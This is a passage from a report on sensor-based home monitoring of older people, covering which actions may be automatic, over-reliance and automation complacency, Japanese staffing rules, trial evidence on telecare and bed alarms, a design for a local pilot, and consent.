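The same test should cover the supplier withdrawing the service. The Cosy smart heating system stopped operating at the end of April 2026, and its maker, geotogether, told customers to go back to their original wall dial if they still had one. By contrast, Which? reports that owners of Google's oldest Nest thermostats could still set the temperature on the device when Google ended support in October 2025. *Google is doing away with Safety Signal on Pixel Watch* (Washenko, 2026) reports that Google is also ending Safety Signal, an emergency feature on its mobile-connected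 watches, by December 2026.

These tests lead to different permissions for different actions:

| Action | Main harm if wrong | State if the system fails | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken prompt | Disturbance, confusion | Silent, and a responder knows | Automatic in waking hours |
| Lights on | Disturbed sleep | Wall switches still work | Automatic |
| Heating | A cold or overheated room | Separate thermostat keeps the minimum | Automatic within fixed limits |
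| Cooker off | Spoiled meal | Off, with a reset button beside it | Automatic on a direct hazard signal |
| Water off | No tap water or toilet | Valve still turns by hand | Automatic if a leak and water flow agree |
| Medicine release | Overdose or missed dose | Locked, and a carer gives the dose | Prescribed schedule only |
| Emergency call | Crew diverted, unwanted treatment | Pendant and call centre still work | Human check first, unless minutes are critical |
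| Locking the resident in | Confinement, trapped in a fire | Door opens from inside by hand | Never automatic |
| Forced entry | Damage and fear | Responder has another way in | Human decision only |

Before switching on an automatic action, the provider can run the software for a trial period in which it records the actions it would have taken without taking them. If it would cut off each cooker once a year on average, 1,000 homes would produce about 80 proposed cut-offs in a month. Staff can check each one with the resident or a relative before they forget what happened. They should count an unnecessary cut-off as an error even if the software would have reversed it a minute later. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of software agents that work with people, applies the same rule to unsafe actions that are later corrected.

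The trial cannot show how residents will react to the real action, so the provider should start with a few homes where someone can visit quickly. Residents and responders also need one clearly marked control that stops all learned actions while leaving alerts and the minimum temperature in place.

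## Preventing over-reliance

Over-reliance means trusting the system beyond what it can detect, most often by taking a lack of alerts as proof that all is well. It is the opposite error to alarm fatigue, which makes a responder trust alerts too little. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings*, calls acting on a warning "compliance" and holding back when there is no warning "reliance".

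In the American study of 48 low-income homes, one resident ignored alerts after deciding that the system had misread their movements. Fritz and colleagues report that another took the absence of an alert as a sign of being well, despite recent symptoms. One person can make both mistakes. For example, a son might mute his alerts but assume that someone would ring if anything were wrong.

Silence does carry some information. In the example service, a resident has a real event on 1 day in 100. The system is silent on 20% of those days and on 95% of ordinary days, so the probability that she needed help on a silent day is

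(0.2 × 0.01) / (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.99) = 0.2%

On average, then, the absence of an alert lowers the chance that she needs help from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 470. But if she wakes up feeling ill, and her symptoms alone suggest a 30% chance that she needs help, the absence of an alert lowers that chance only to 8%. If the sensors cannot detect her illness, an alert is no more likely than on an ordinary day, so the chance stays at 30%.

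### Why people stop checking

Psychologists call it automation complacency when people check an automated system too little because it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Volunteers in a simulated cockpit steered, managed fuel and looked for faults missed by an automated system that monitored the gauges and corrected faults. The system's reliability stayed the same for some volunteers and switched between 87.5% and 56.25% every ten minutes for others.

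Volunteers whose system behaved consistently noticed 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those whose system kept changing. When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures. Complacency therefore seems to occur only when a system behaves consistently and people have something else to do, as is the case for a relative who has a job and uses an app that rarely sends alerts.

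The cockpit system failed many times an hour, but people have far less chance to learn from a home system's failures. In the example service, a family would experience a missed event only about once every 500 days.

Raising the alert threshold to reduce alarm fatigue can make over-reliance worse. More real problems go undetected, so the absence of an alert is weaker evidence that the person is safe, but people may trust it more because alerts are rarer. In an experiment with 32 students, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007, *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*) found that frequent false alarms reduced both compliance (responding to alerts) and reliance (trusting the absence of alerts).

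### Residents and families

Fritz and colleagues told every resident beforehand that a lack of alerts did not mean good health, but one resident still took it that way. Someone with dementia might also forget the warning. The lack of alerts often had nothing to do with health, because the system held alerts back overnight and at weekends.

*Placing assistive technology and telecare in everyday practices of people with dementia* (Lariviere, Poland and colleagues, 2021) describes how families in England adjusted to new devices. A researcher spent 208 hours with ten people with dementia and their carers. The son of one man, given the pseudonym Arthur Clyde, visited at least one day each weekend to check whether Arthur had eaten the meals prepared for him. After Arthur began wearing a falls detector, his son visited less often. Instead, the son rang on Saturdays and Sundays to ask about the meals,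 and said he had "peace of mind" that the call centre would tell him about a fall.

The falls detector replaced the visit's check for falls, but it could not detect an uneaten meal. Checking whether the man had eaten was left to a phone call, which was unreliable because someone with moderate dementia may not remember.

In another family, a daughter living in a different county used an activity monitor to check on her father. The app suggested that he often got up and walked around, but the researcher rarely saw him leave his chair. On the fifth monthly visit, the dog jumped onto the couch in front of the sensor. The researcher asked the daughter whether she might have been monitoring the dog, and the daughter began to wonder how often her father really moved.

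The nine households that Lariviere and colleagues studied in depth show that over-reliance can begin with a reasonable decision by an attentive relative. The sample is too small to estimate how often families visit less or misread the data.

### Care home staff

Some homes install sensors so that staff can check on residents less often. Night rounds wake people up, and a carer may have to lean close to a sleeping resident's face to see whether she is breathing. Japan's health ministry (厚生労働省) reported in 2025 that scheduled room visits fell from 7.3 to 4.0 per resident per night after homes introduced or extended monitoring. Checks of incontinence pads rose from 0.5 to 0.8 a night, and staff said that live information sometimes prompted extra visits. Visits made for a specific reason had therefore replaced some of the scheduled rounds.

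*介護現場DX推進事業 業務報告資料*, a report by the Japanese city of Shizuoka, describes a careful reduction in staff rounds at a home with sleep sensors. The home moved from hourly to two-hourly rounds, but kept hourly rounds for residents who were dying, feverish, restless at night, likely to fall or recently involved in an accident. Staff still changed pads and turned people in bed. However, the home's final goal was to end rounds for everyone whose safety the sensor could confirm. A sensor that detects breathing can't show whether a resident is in pain or lying in a wet bed.

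A larger Japanese ministry evaluation, *介護テクノロジー等による生産性向上の取組に関する調査及び効果測定事業* (2026), recorded a case of complacency in one home. Staff noticed that a monitoring sensor was showing an error but left it that way for a whole day, because they expected the error to clear by itself and were less concerned about a fairly independent resident. Staff now check the sensor before each night shift.

### Staffing rules tied to sensors

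Budget decisions can also lead to over-reliance. In 2024, Japan lowered the minimum night staffing in geriatric health facilities, which provide nursing and rehabilitation, from 2 people to 1.6. According to the ministry's summary of the rule, every resident must have a monitoring sensor and every night worker must use a communication device such as a headset. The change followed a similar one for nursing homes in 2021, according to a ministry notice. If 1.6 is an average over a ten-hour night, one worker could be alone for four hours.

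The rule requires at least one worker to be present at all times. The home must try the arrangement for three months before a committee that includes night staff confirms that it is safe. The home must also check equipment regularly, have staff nearby who can come in an emergency, and continue to visit residents who need it.

In the ministry's 2025 report, eight group homes for people with dementia tried to reach the lower staffing level, the equivalent of 1.6 night workers for two units. Only one managed it, by giving staff longer breaks. Workers at that home worried that one person could not cope if several residents woke at once, especially on different floors. In the other seven homes, care took more time than before, partly because residents' abilities had declined.

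A separate rule lets some private care homes employ 0.9 staff for every three residents instead of 1, so a home with 60 residents could have 18 staff instead of 20. The 2026 evaluation followed 12 homes that tried this staffing level, using monitoring equipment and a new division of tasks. Four homes reported accidents and four reported near misses, but counting the homes that had any accident doesn't show whether accidents became more common.

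The managers' accounts differed widely. One home cut its night staff from two to one, and falls increased among residents who got up without calling for help. The manager thought the residents might have been trying not to bother the only worker. Another home reported far fewer accidents and near misses. It had chosen carefully which residents would trigger alerts, and nurses used the sensor data to spot early signs of illness.

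Staff also rated the wellbeing of 548 residents. The share in the highest of four bands fell from 31% before the change to 20% at the last assessment, while the share in the lowest rose from 5% to 11%. The cause is unknown because the trial had no comparison homes. Residents may have declined for other reasons over those months, and one home suspected that different raters had used different standards. The trial was safer than a permanent cut would be, because workers taken off care duties could step in when calls overlapped.

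The ministry estimated that, across ten nursing homes, a night worker with sensors in every room could look after about 1.3 times as many residents. Results for individual homes ranged from 0.75 to 1.88 times the usual number, so the average is a poor guide for any one home. For four of the homes, the ministry only compared the minutes spent per resident before and after the sensors were introduced. By that measure, a worker who skips a necessary visit looks more productive, and a budget based on it can count missed visits as spare capacity.

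In a survey of more than 1,000 Japanese nursing homes, *Nursing Home Staffing and Quality* found fewer pressure ulcers where there were more staff per resident. Better-staffed homes may differ in other ways, but the link is plausible, since a bed sensor can record that someone has not moved for hours but cannot turn her over. Members of a ministry advisory council disagreed about how far to relax night staffing. A council paper from November 2023 records a call to relax it further and a warning that accidents would follow as the programme spread.

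Sensors can also replace care that nobody has agreed to fund. In the American housing blocks that offered QuietCare sensors, a resident called Sarah needed a home aide but did not qualify for public funding and could not afford one. She was offered the sensors instead. Berridge and colleagues report that a Russian-born neighbour complained angrily to the social worker on her behalf. Others asked, "Why should I depend on a piece of plastic for my life?"

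### Replacing daily visits with weekly ones

Suppose a carer visits a resident every day, and an event can happen at any time. The carer finds it after 12 hours on average. The provider then installs a system that catches 80% of events within an hour, and cuts the visits to one a week. Events that the system misses wait an average of 84 hours, half a week, so the overall average is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 84 = 17.6 hours

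Residents now wait longer on average, even though the system works as promised. To match daily visits, it would need a sensitivity s of 72/83, or about 87%, which solves s × 1 + (1 − s) × 84 = 12.

| Arrangement | Average wait | Events that wait over 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Daily visits only | 12 hours | None |
| Weekly visits only | 84 hours | 86% |
| Weekly visits and the system | 17.6 hours | 17% |
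| Visits every 3.5 days and the system | 9.2 hours | 14% |
| Daily visits and the system | 3.2 hours | None |

Some reduction in visits could be defensible by this measure. With the system in place, the average time before someone notices an event stays below 12 hours as long as visits are no more than about four and a half days apart. Visits every 3.5 days with the system give a shorter average delay than daily visits without it, but one event in seven would still go unnoticed for more than a day, which could be fatal for someone lying on the floor.

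The result also depends on how often responders act on alerts. If they act on only half, the system in effect catches 40% of events, and the average wait with weekly visits rises to about 51 hours. These calculations leave out everything else a visitor does, such as heating a meal or noticing a bruise.

### When monitoring adds contact

The best argument for monitoring in the table is that the same system cuts the average wait from 84 hours to 17.6 for a resident who has only one visit a week to begin with. Whether monitoring makes her safer depends on what it replaces. Some residents in the QuietCare buildings accepted monitoring because they had little family contact, so they may have had few visits to lose.

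Alerts can also prompt human contact. Staff in the 48-home study contacted each resident an average of about 22 times over six months. One resident said that the system made them feel "safe and supported", and another saw a sensor light at night and thought, "I'm not alone". Asked how likely they were to recommend the system, 33 people gave an average rating of 8.7 out of 10, while 15 gave no rating. Residents valued the contact with nurses and health workers most, so a provider that used the sensors without the staff should not expect the same response.

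Monitoring may also improve relationships. Working carers in Scotland told Spann and colleagues that frequent phone calls to check on a parent could seem patronising, while checking through a camera with two-way sound took seconds. A daughter who no longer has to ask whether her mother is up can talk with her about other things. Spann and colleagues still warn against treating technology as a substitute for sustained investment in health and social care.

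### Countermeasures

#### Stating what the system cannot detect

A warning at installation is necessary, but the 48-home study shows that it isn't enough. Fritz and colleagues recommend clear alert rules and thresholds, along with an explicit message that a lack of alerts does not mean stable health. Nobody has shown that this wording changes behaviour, but a provider can at least avoid designs that encourage people to equate the two. A green tick beside the resident's name suggests that she is well, whereas a message such as "Movement in the kitchen at 9.10; the system cannot tell whether she has eaten" is harder to misread.

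A demonstration may prevent over-reliance better than a notice. The daughter with the activity monitor changed her mind when she saw the dog in front of the sensor. An installer could walk through each room with the family, let the pet in, and show which movements appear in the app.

Families also need to know the limits of devices that intervene automatically. One woman in Lariviere's study had an automatic cut-off on her cooker. Her granddaughter took a burning pot off the heat and put it on the worktop, where it started a fire that the cut-off could not prevent. The housing manager then decided to remove the cooker, and the woman could no longer cook her own Caribbean food.

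#### Contact that alerts never replace

The provider should agree a minimum schedule of visits and calls that goes ahead even when the system raises no alerts. The Japanese rule similarly requires night visits to residents who need them. No trial has established the best schedule, but the example gives a rough idea of the benefit. Suppose weekly visits continue and someone also rings every day. If the first call after an event the system missed identifies it 70% of the time, and the remaining missed events are found at the next visit, the average wait falls from 17.6 hours to about 7.5.

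Scheduled calls should cover what the sensors cannot, such as pain, mood, appetite and whether the resident has taken her tablets. A resident with dementia who always answers that she is fine needs scheduled visits instead.

#### Rehearsing a missed event

Laboratory evidence for rehearsing system failures is fairly good. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to manage a simulated plant with an automated adviser. Those who experienced some of its failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. Relatives might benefit too, though nobody has tested this in home care.

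One family in Lariviere's study used something close to a drill. When Violet Draper fell, her falls detector, a pendant, did not react, and she did not press the button because she did not want to be a bother. Her son replaced the pendant with a wristband and reminded her every day to press it. When she later broke her leg, the automatic detection failed again, but she remembered to press the button and help came.

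To test for over-reliance, the provider can switch off one sensor while a carer is with the resident and time how long the family or call centre takes to notice the missing data. A test alert checks only whether people respond to alerts. The resident should agree to the drill beforehand, and staff must restore the sensor before the carer leaves. Two drills a year would show a family more failures than it would otherwise see in two years.

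#### Counting visits after installation

Families may not notice that they are visiting less, and the provider will not know unless it asks. The change in Arthur Clyde's care was noticed because a researcher was visiting every month. A provider can count visits and calls for four weeks before installation, and again three months and one year after it. The front-door sensor can help, but it cannot identify who came in. Relatives should know if the provider uses it to count their visits.

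If a family starts visiting less often, staff can ring to ask why, since the cause may be a holiday or a new job. If the family has decided that the sensors make some visits unnecessary, staff can discuss what those visits achieved and arrange another way to do it. The provider should also count paid visits and base any decision to cut them on the resident's needs, never on the presence of sensors alone.

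## Testing whether monitoring helps

An accurate alert benefits a resident only if it prompts timely action that would not have happened anyway. On an average day in the example service, 10 residents have an event and the software flags 8 of them. Suppose responders reach 6 of the 8 in time to help, but a carer would have found 4 of those 6 within the hour on a routine visit. The system has then made a difference to 2 of the 10 residents, although its sensitivity is 80%.

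Few studies test whether alerts help the person being monitored. Many of the 78 dementia studies that Lai and colleagues reviewed focused on developing algorithms, often without long-term trials, so there is little evidence on how the systems perform over time or whether people accept them. The review left out papers that reported only technical measures such as sensitivity, so the wider literature probably focuses even more on algorithms.

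### How accuracy tests mislead

Software can score well by recognising people instead of illness. Suppose a supplier has 100 days of records from each of 20 residents. Ten residents have repeated infections, totalling 60 days per person, and the other ten have none. If the supplier splits the days at random between training and testing, every resident appears in both sets. Software that has learned only to tell the residents apart can flag every day from the first ten. It catches every infected day and wrongly flags 400 of the 1,400 healthy ones, so its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity 71%, even though it would be useless for a new resident.

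A personal baseline has to come from the resident's own past, so a fair test must include some of her data. The supplier should choose the method and all its settings using one group of people, then have the software learn baselines for a second group and measure its accuracy only on the days after each person's learning period. The urinary infection model was tested on people who were not in its training data, which makes its modest accuracy more believable than many higher figures.

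Simulated problems are usually too easy to detect. Suppose a resident spends an average of 60 minutes a day in the kitchen, with a standard deviation of 15, and the system sends an alert when the daily total falls below 30. If a developer simulates illness by deleting all kitchen activity, the system will catch every case. If real illness cuts her average to 40 minutes with the same spread, the system will send an alert on about a quarter of the days she is ill. Simulation is still an inexpensive way to test whether software can detect a change of a known size, but it cannot show which changes illness causes.

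A study can overstate the software's sensitivity if clinicians test only the people they already suspect of being ill. Imagine 100 infections, of which 60 cause obvious confusion or restlessness, so staff take a sample. The software flags 48 of these. The other 40 cause no obvious signs, so nobody takes a sample. These are the people who most need the software to detect their infections, but it flags only 8 of them. The published sensitivity would be 80% (48 of 60), but the true figure is 56% (56 of 100).

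The most common gap is probably that studies don't check days without alerts. *Acceptability Among Community Healthcare Nurses of Intelligent Wireless Sensor-system Technology* (Cohen, Kampel and Verloo, 2017) describes a pilot in which 34 older people in the Swiss canton of Valais had sensors at home for three months. The system learned each person's behaviour over two weeks and sent an alert when it changed by more than 20%. Community nurses assessed 608 alerts and found 137 (22.5%) directly useful and 337 (55.4%) irrelevant. Another 94 needed a further call or visit, and 40 were technical errors.

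The system also missed two falls, probably because the old houses had many small rooms and too few well-placed sensors. These are only the known misses, so the system's sensitivity can't be calculated from them. The nurses judged the information "useful", but that does not establish that patients benefited from it.

### Trials that followed residents

The most encouraging result comes from a University of Missouri trial in 13 American assisted living communities, where older people live in their own flats with nursing staff on site. Researchers randomly assigned 86 residents to live with sensors and 85 to usual care, and followed them for about a year. The sensors measured residents' activity and walking, as well as their breathing, pulse and restlessness in bed. Nurses received immediate fall alerts and an email each morning about changes in the previous day, according to AMDA's *Sensors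 Aid in Detection, Intervention of Illness/Decline in Assisted Living Residents* (2017).

The comparison group declined faster on several measures of walking. Their walking speed fell by 0.073 metres per second, more than the 0.05 that the researchers counted as important but less than the 0.1 threshold many clinicians use. Health care costs did not differ. The trial had fewer than 90 people in each group, and comparing several walking measures made a chance difference more likely. It tested sensors together with on-site nurses who could examine a resident the same morning, so a family 50 miles away that gets the same email should expect less benefit.

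This system did learn a baseline, comparing each measure with the resident's previous two weeks (Lane, Rantz and Skubic, 2019, *TRANSLATING RESEARCH TO PRACTICE*). A rolling baseline that short would miss most slow declines. If the system slowed the loss of walking speed, it probably did so by helping nurses treat sudden illnesses that would otherwise have left residents weaker.

#### Telecare in England

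Much larger trials of telecare found no clear benefit. *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services* (Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues, 2013) reports on the Whole Systems Demonstrator, which followed 2,600 people with social care needs from 217 general practices. Researchers randomly chose which practices' patients received telecare. Those patients had a pendant alarm and about four other devices on average, such as bed sensors, medication dispensers and smoke detectors.

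Over 12 months, 46.8% of the telecare group and 49.2% of the comparison group went into hospital, a difference that chance could easily explain. Deaths and moves into care homes were almost identical. The results are still consistent with a relative reduction in hospital admissions of up to 13%. Steventon and colleagues also adjusted for differences between the groups in two ways. The result was statistically significant with one adjustment (P = 0.042) but not with the other (P = 0.202). A supplier could quote only the first, so a buyer should ask which analysis the researchers had chosen in advance.

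A later trial called ATTILA specifically recruited people with dementia, which the earlier trial had not set out to do. In *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living*, Howard, Gathercole and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 248 people in England to a full package of devices and 247 to a group that could have only smoke and carbon monoxide detectors and a pendant.

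The main result was a hazard ratio of 0.84, meaning that the group with the full package moved permanently into care at a 16% lower rate than the other group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.63 to 1.12, so the result is consistent with anything from a 37% reduction to a 12% increase. Before the researchers adjusted for the full-package group's slightly better daily abilities at the start, the ratio was 0.75 and looked close to a clear benefit.

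Fewer people with the full package moved because they could no longer manage daily activities (14 against 29), but more moved because of worries about safety (12 against 4). These numbers are small and come from a long list of reasons, but Howard and colleagues suggest that the devices may have made families more aware of danger and so shortened some people's time at home. In the English councils, Wherton and colleagues also found that activity data sometimes raised new worries, although one daughter said that sensors allowed her father, who refused all home care, to keep living alone.

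People with the full package also rated their own quality of life lower. Over two years, this amounted to 0.105 fewer quality-adjusted life years, a measure that weights each year of life by its quality. Carers' ratings of these people's quality of life showed no difference, and many of the self-ratings were missing. *The impact of assistive technology on burden and psychological well‐being* (Davies, Brini and colleagues, 2020) found no difference in the carers' own burden, anxiety or depression over six months.

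ATTILA tested telecare as English councils delivered it, and the equipment often did not match the needs found in the assessment. A better-run service might get better results. Neither Steventon nor Howard describes equipment that learned a resident's routine, so these trials do not show whether learned baselines help, but they do make it unsafe to assume that more sensors mean fewer admissions.

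#### Predicting hospital admissions in France

A study with no comparison group can also produce an impressive result. *Postimplementation Evaluation in Assisted Living Facilities of an eHealth Medical Device* (Veyron, Deparis and colleagues, 2024) evaluated Presage Care, made by Veyron's own company, in seven French facilities. Care assistants answered 23 yes-or-no questions about each resident after a visit, and an existing model used the answers to predict the risk of an emergency admission within 14 days. The system used no home sensors and did not learn a personal baseline.

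The 118 residents had 38 emergency admissions, and an alert preceded 29 of them. The researchers counted every admission, so they could also count the 9 that the system missed. Of the 92 alerts, 29 came before an admission, a predictive value of 32%. The paper also reports that 99.4% of the assessments without an alert were not followed by an admission. Admissions followed only 2.1% of all assessments, so even a system that never sent an alert would have been right 97.9% of the time.

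Veyron and colleagues base their claim of benefit on what happened after the 92 alerts. The 46 that led to an intervention were followed by 4 admissions, and the 46 that didn't were followed by 25. They conclude that intervening prevented admissions in over 91% of cases, but the causation could easily run the other way. Staff took two days on average to respond, so a resident who went into hospital the day after an alert had little chance of getting an intervention first. Also, 19 of the 46 interventions were social, a category that included workshops and reviews of home help, which seem unlikely to prevent an emergency within two weeks. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to choose at random which alerts staff saw.

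| System | Learned a personal baseline? | Comparison group | Effect on residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| American sensors (AMDA) | Yes, previous two weeks | Random | Slower decline in walking, same costs |
| Swiss sensors (Cohen and colleagues) | Yes, two weeks | Random | Not reported; nurses rated the alerts |
| Whole Systems Demonstrator (Steventon and colleagues) | None described | Random, by practice | No clear effect on admissions |
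| ATTILA (Howard and colleagues) | None described | Random | No clear delay in entering care |
| Presage Care (Veyron and colleagues) | No, staff questionnaire | None | Unknown |

### Bed and chair alarms

Hospitals have tested bed and chair alarms far more thoroughly than anyone has tested home monitoring. A pressure pad sounds an alarm or pages a nurse when a patient at risk of falling gets up. These alarms apply the same rule to every patient instead of learning each patient's baseline.

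*Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when hospitals in Melbourne use fewer mobilisation alarms. Eighteen wards began with their usual alarms. In randomly chosen months, pairs of wards switched either to using alarms for under 3% of patients or to using none. The trial covered 157,037 bed days, where a bed day is one patient in a bed for one day.

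A committee from the hospitals had voted that alarms would be worth their cost and disturbance only if they prevented at least 2 falls per 1,000 bed days. The researchers then tested whether they could rule out an increase in falls that large when alarms were used less or not at all. They could narrowly rule it out for reduced use, where the upper limit of the estimate was barely below 2.00, but not for no alarms, where the limit was 3.68.

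A full 30-bed ward has 10,950 bed days a year and would have about 109 falls at the usual rate in the trial. The best estimate is that reducing alarm use would add about 2 falls a year, but the committee's margin would have allowed up to 22. Another hospital might reasonably reject that margin. Wards also struggled to follow the plan, and those meant to have no alarms had none in only 29 of 45 monthly records. Patients on these wards reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less often.

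Earlier trials had not found a reduction in falls either. The Melbourne protocol, *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty*, cites a 2018 review that combined two trials and estimated a relative risk of 0.93. The interval ran from 0.38 to 2.24, so alarms could have prevented most falls or doubled them. A later trial of wireless motion alarms found that more patients fell with the alarms, though this may have been due to chance.

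*Systematic Review and Meta-Analyses of Mobilization Alarms for Prevention of Falls* (Haines, Stephen and colleagues, 2026) has since narrowed the range by combining 11 randomised trials. The fall rate with alarms was 0.93 times the rate without them (0.83 to 1.04), and the rate of falls causing injury was the same. If the small difference is real, alarms prevent about two falls a year on a full 30-bed ward.

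Studies without random allocation looked much more favourable, and Haines and colleagues found a possible reason. In studies that were not registered in advance, the last few months of data tended to be unusually good, so managers may have stopped collecting data after a run of good results. In earlier simulations, freedom to choose when a study starts and stops could raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to 27%. A provider that judges its own pilot month by month and announces the result after a few good months can unintentionally make the same error.

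### What this means for homes

Bed alarms probably fail to prevent falls because a fall takes seconds. Pu and colleagues cite an observational study in which 52% of alarms were false and nurses who were not already in the room took an average of 65 seconds to respond. Even when the alarm is correct, the patient has often fallen by then. A relative or mobile responder takes far longer to arrive than a nurse on a ward, so a home alert sent as a resident stands up is unlikely to prevent a fall.

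The main purpose of a home fall alert is to shorten the time a person spends on the floor, which the hospital trials do not test. A resident who lives alone may lie undiscovered overnight, but this rarely happens to patients on a ward. A supplier who promises fewer falls needs much stronger evidence than one who promises quicker help, and a buyer should judge each by the outcome it promised. Hospital evidence on dementia is also limited. Haines and colleagues found only one study on a dementia ward, which had favourable results but was not randomised.

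Illness and slow decline leave more time to respond, which may be why the American sensors did better. The difficulty then is finding a useful response. One Swiss nurse phoned a patient after an alert that she had been going out less. The patient agreed that she had and asked why this worried the nurse, so a correct alert led only to an awkward call. An alert about a urinary infection is more likely to help because a clinician can test for the infection and treat it.

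### A protocol for a local pilot

The 48-home study had no comparison group, so it could not show what would have happened to its residents without sensors. A provider with 1,000 homes can create a comparison group at little extra cost, because it will probably install the sensors in stages anyway. It can choose 500 homes at random to get them first and install them in the rest six months later.

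Before the first installation, the provider should publicly register the plan, including the main outcome, the analysis and the end date. The provider should also run a short technical phase before starting to count outcomes. *Real-Time Detection of Behavioral Anomalies of Older People Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a French study in which 5 people were to try the system for four months before the main six-month follow-up of 25 people.

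#### Outcomes

Managers care about hospital admissions and hospitals already record them, but a trial that uses admission as its main outcome needs many participants to detect a small effect. To reliably detect a difference as small as the one in the Whole Systems Demonstrator, 49.2% against 46.8%, it would need about 6,800 people in each group. With 500 in each, it could reliably detect only a fall at least as large as one from 49% to 40%.

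The time between the start of a problem and the arrival of help is a better measure than admissions, because an alert should affect it first and problems are more common. The main outcome could be the share of problems in which the resident waited more than six hours for help. The provider has to count problems the same way in both groups, so it cannot rely on the alerts. Instead, an interviewer can ring each home every four weeks and ask whether the resident needed help in the past seven days, when the problem began and when someone came.

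This means 250 calls a week, or about 42 staff hours at ten minutes each. If residents average one event every 100 days, the calls will identify about 227 events in each group over six months. That gives about an 80% chance of detecting a drop in long waits from 40% to 27%, or slightly less if a few residents have many of the events. Residents with dementia may not remember events, so the interviewer should also ask a carer and check ambulance and care records.

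The pilot should also record what might get worse. *Alarm with care*, the plan for an American trial to cut fall alarms on 30 hospital units, calls these balancing measures and includes falls and injuries among them. For a home service, they include broken sleep, fewer family visits and moves into care, with the reason for each move. Residents should rate their own quality of life whenever they can, because in ATTILA their ratings differed from the ones carers gave on their behalf.

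Official records can fill gaps in the data when participants stop responding. About half of the carers in ATTILA had dropped out of the follow-up after two years. In the Canadian trial described in *Passive Remote Monitoring Technologies’ Influence on Home Care Clients’ Ability to Stay*, participants gave their health insurance numbers so researchers could use provincial records to see who had entered a higher level of care a year later.

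#### Comparison group

Homes waiting for monitoring should keep all their usual care, along with smoke detectors and a pendant alarm if they need them. The pilot then measures what the learned baseline adds to this basic package, which is what the provider needs to know when deciding whether to adopt it.

Staff should assess every resident's daily abilities before randomisation, then randomise separately within more and less able groups. The ATTILA trial could not do this. Leroi, Woolham and colleagues (2013) explain in *Does telecare prolong community living in dementia?* that the councils feared assessing people before randomisation would delay urgent support. The groups then differed by chance, and the main result depended on correcting for this difference.

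Sensors often come with extra human attention. In the trial described in Penn Medicine's *Sense4Safety Fall Prevention Intervention*, sensor alerts connect older people with a coach who helps them reduce their risk of falling. If such a program works, the coaching might account for all of the benefit. A provider can separate the effect of the sensors from that of the attention by making a similar number of friendly calls, on a fixed schedule, to homes still waiting for sensors. If those homes do just as well, the provider can buy calls instead of sensors.

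#### Checking silent days

The interviews in the monitored homes also show which events the system missed. The interviewer should not know whether the system raised an alert that week. Someone else then compares the reported events with the alert log.

The interviews ask about a whole week because missed events are rare. If staff instead rang 10 randomly chosen homes each day and asked only about that day, they would make 1,800 calls in 180 days and find about 4 missed events. With so few, the estimate of sensitivity could be anywhere from about 60% to 93%. The four-weekly interviews cover about 22,750 days in the monitored homes and should find about 45 missed events and 182 that the system caught. If people remember accurately, that would put the sensitivity between about 75% and 85%.

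#### Stopping rule

Monitoring could make waits longer if families visit less and the alerts do not make up for it. The provider should agree in advance with residents, families and staff how much harm would end the pilot. The Melbourne researchers also used their margin of 2 falls per 1,000 bed days as a limit for stopping their trial. They checked every month whether the wards with fewer alarms had exceeded it, and no check led them to stop.

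A similar rule for homes might stop the pilot if long waits become more common in the monitored group by over 5 percentage points, beyond what chance could explain. Such a rule would be slow to trigger, because after two months, with only about 75 events in each group, the difference would have to reach roughly 21 points.

Individual cases therefore need a faster rule. If a resident dies or is seriously injured after an unanswered alert, or during a fault that nobody noticed, the provider should pause new installations that day. Someone independent of the supplier should then decide whether the same failure could happen in the other homes. If it could, those residents need daily calls or visits until the provider has fixed the problem.

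Good results should not end the pilot early. A promising second month may be luck, and the waiting homes will get the system after six months if it proves useful.

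## Assigning oversight and meeting the law

Before anyone installs a sensor, the resident must agree, or someone with legal authority must decide for her. Residents may agree to a system they don't like. In the American housing blocks that offered QuietCare, a Chinese-speaking social worker told Berridge and colleagues that Asian residents accepted the system "because I promoted it", although she knew they did not like it. These residents relied on social workers to reach public services, so they may have found it hard to refuse. By contrast, none of the more than 200 Russian-speaking residents signed up.

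The social workers avoided the words "monitor" and "image" when they described the sensors, and some residents still suspected a hidden camera. In *Breathing Room in Monitored Space*, Berridge (2016) drew on 49 interviews in the same buildings and found that when staff followed up an alert, they did not tell residents why. Staff feared that residents would feel spied on and turn against the system. They also knew that many users did not understand how much the system could do. If a resident doesn't know that a record of a restless night prompted a visit, she cannot object to the recording or explain that she was up watching a film.

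Residents complained about false alerts as well as privacy. Every resident who had an ambulance crew arrive after a false alert found it intensely embarrassing. Berridge (2017), in *Active subjects of passive monitoring*, reports that the technology relied on assumptions about how older people live, which led to unwanted interruptions and threatened residents' freedom to behave as they liked. Residents wanted privacy, control and company as well as safety, while staff and relatives focused on safety and efficiency.

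*Medicaid Becomes the First Third-Party Payer to Cover Passive Remote Monitoring* cites a warning that people may "normalize" their behaviour while they are monitored. If a resident stays in bed at 3am because getting up might lead to a phone call, she has lost some freedom, and her baseline partly reflects her efforts to avoid alerts.

The study of 48 low-income homes handled consent better. Fritz and colleagues held information meetings, then went through the consent form privately with each interested person in their preferred language. Of the 63 people who agreed, 15 later withdrew, 14 of them before installation. Their reasons included privacy, lack of time and intrusive questions from the internet company. A provider can leave a week between signature and installation to give residents the same chance to change their minds.

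A signed consent form is weak evidence that a resident understands the monitoring. Staff can ask her to explain in her own words what the sensors record, who sees the data, what happens after an alert and how she can stop it. If she thinks the sensors will prevent falls, she has misunderstood what she agreed to.

### Consent when the resident has dementia

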